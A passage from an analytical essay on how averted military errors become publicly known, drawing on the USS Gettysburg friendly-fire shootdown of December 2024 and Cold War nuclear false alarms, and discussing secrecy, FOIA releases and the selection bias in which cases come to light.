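Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, published Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the investigation came out. He relies on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain. He writes that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly signal from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the tracking. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the computer delayed the message. A woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to react.

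If Eyer is right, at least three people identified the jet correctly, but none of them stopped the missile. Their attempts became known because they failed. If the second operator had shouted across the room and the captain had held fire, the jet would have landed, and probably nobody would have investigated why the button had not worked.

*The aircraft that the ship did not fire at*

The third aircraft may be such a case. Someone on the Gettysburg may have recognised it as friendly, which would be a save. The radio call may have made the crew stop, or the computer may have reclassified the track. An order from the strike group's staff is less likely, given how long they took to react. The accounts in Air Force Times, TWZ, Task & Purpose and Business Insider all draw on the investigation, and none gives the reason. Of the four reports the Navy released that day, this one was the most heavily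 redacted, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The 152-page investigation therefore gives the public a detailed explanation of the shot that hit, but doesn't explain why the crew did not fire at the third aircraft.

When a target survives, it is not necessarily because a person made the right decision. Business Insider mentions an earlier incident, in February 2024, in which a German warship targeted an American drone by mistake, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Neither the crew nor a safety device saved the drone.

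### How military saves become known

Secrecy adds another step between an event and the public record. As with any save, someone must notice, report and categorize the event, but then someone must also release or leak it. For the cases above, that last step took from days to decades.

| Event | What the public knew at first | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Radar false alarm, October 1979 | Nothing | A short entry in the Senate report of 1980, and Odom's account of the call in 2022 |
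| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Press reports within two days | Moscow's secret complaint and internal memos, by 2012 |
| Computer error, May 1980 | Nothing | Its existence, in 2012 |
| Petrov's decision, September 1983 | Nothing | A general's memoirs and interviews with Petrov, in the 1990s |
| Gettysburg's second jet, December 2024 | Nothing | A leak to Fox News, and the investigation in December 2025 |
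| Gettysburg's third aircraft, December 2024 | Nothing | The investigation in December 2025, without a reason |

Secret records can still become public. The National Security Archive obtained many of its documents through requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and Sagan donated others. But release can be slow and partial. Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June 1980 came out with so much removed that the archive calls the censorship overzealous. The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, asked several agencies for files on the alarm of 3 June, and most replied that they had none. An agency that gives this reply may never have had a file, may have destroyed it or may not have found it, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

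People publicize cases for their own reasons. Air Force Times reported that accounts from the aircrews the Gettysburg targeted reached social media because the crews were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable. A pilot whom a cruiser targeted for a few seconds but did not fire on may never find out, so he has nothing to complain about. Officials praised human judgment in 1980 after the alarms had become public and they needed to reassure Congress, the press and Moscow. Neither group had much reason to describe an ordinary correct decision that outsiders had not heard about.

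The known cases overstate how reliably operators catch false alarms in nuclear warning and understate how reliably they catch errors in air defense. No nuclear false alarm has led to war, so somebody or something stopped every one on record. Counting only those cases would suggest that operators always catch false alarms, even if they had been lucky or a later safeguard would have stopped the alarm anyway. In air defense, shootdowns lead to inquiries, but false tracks that crews ignore usually do not. A reader who knew only the Tornado, F/A-18 and Gettysburg cases would conclude that operators hardly ever catch the machine's mistakes.

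The famous cases are also unusual among the alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 American display and threat conferences at the first level, and only four of these have counterparts at the second, or roughly one in 960. Typically, a few duty officers checked a heat source against other data. Petrov's case stands out because one named officer made a judgment under pressure and later described it. There is no Soviet equivalent of the Senate's count, so nobody outside Russia can say how many other officers dismissed an alarm, or whether any accepted one that a superior then rejected.

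Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew which signs make a cruiser hold its fire could build a missile that imitates those signs. But governments can publish numbers and general reasons without revealing those details. The United States released the count of missile warning conferences in 1980, at a tense moment in the Cold War. A navy could report how many friendly aircraft its ships targeted in a year, how many they fired at, and whether a person, a machine or chance prevented the other attacks.
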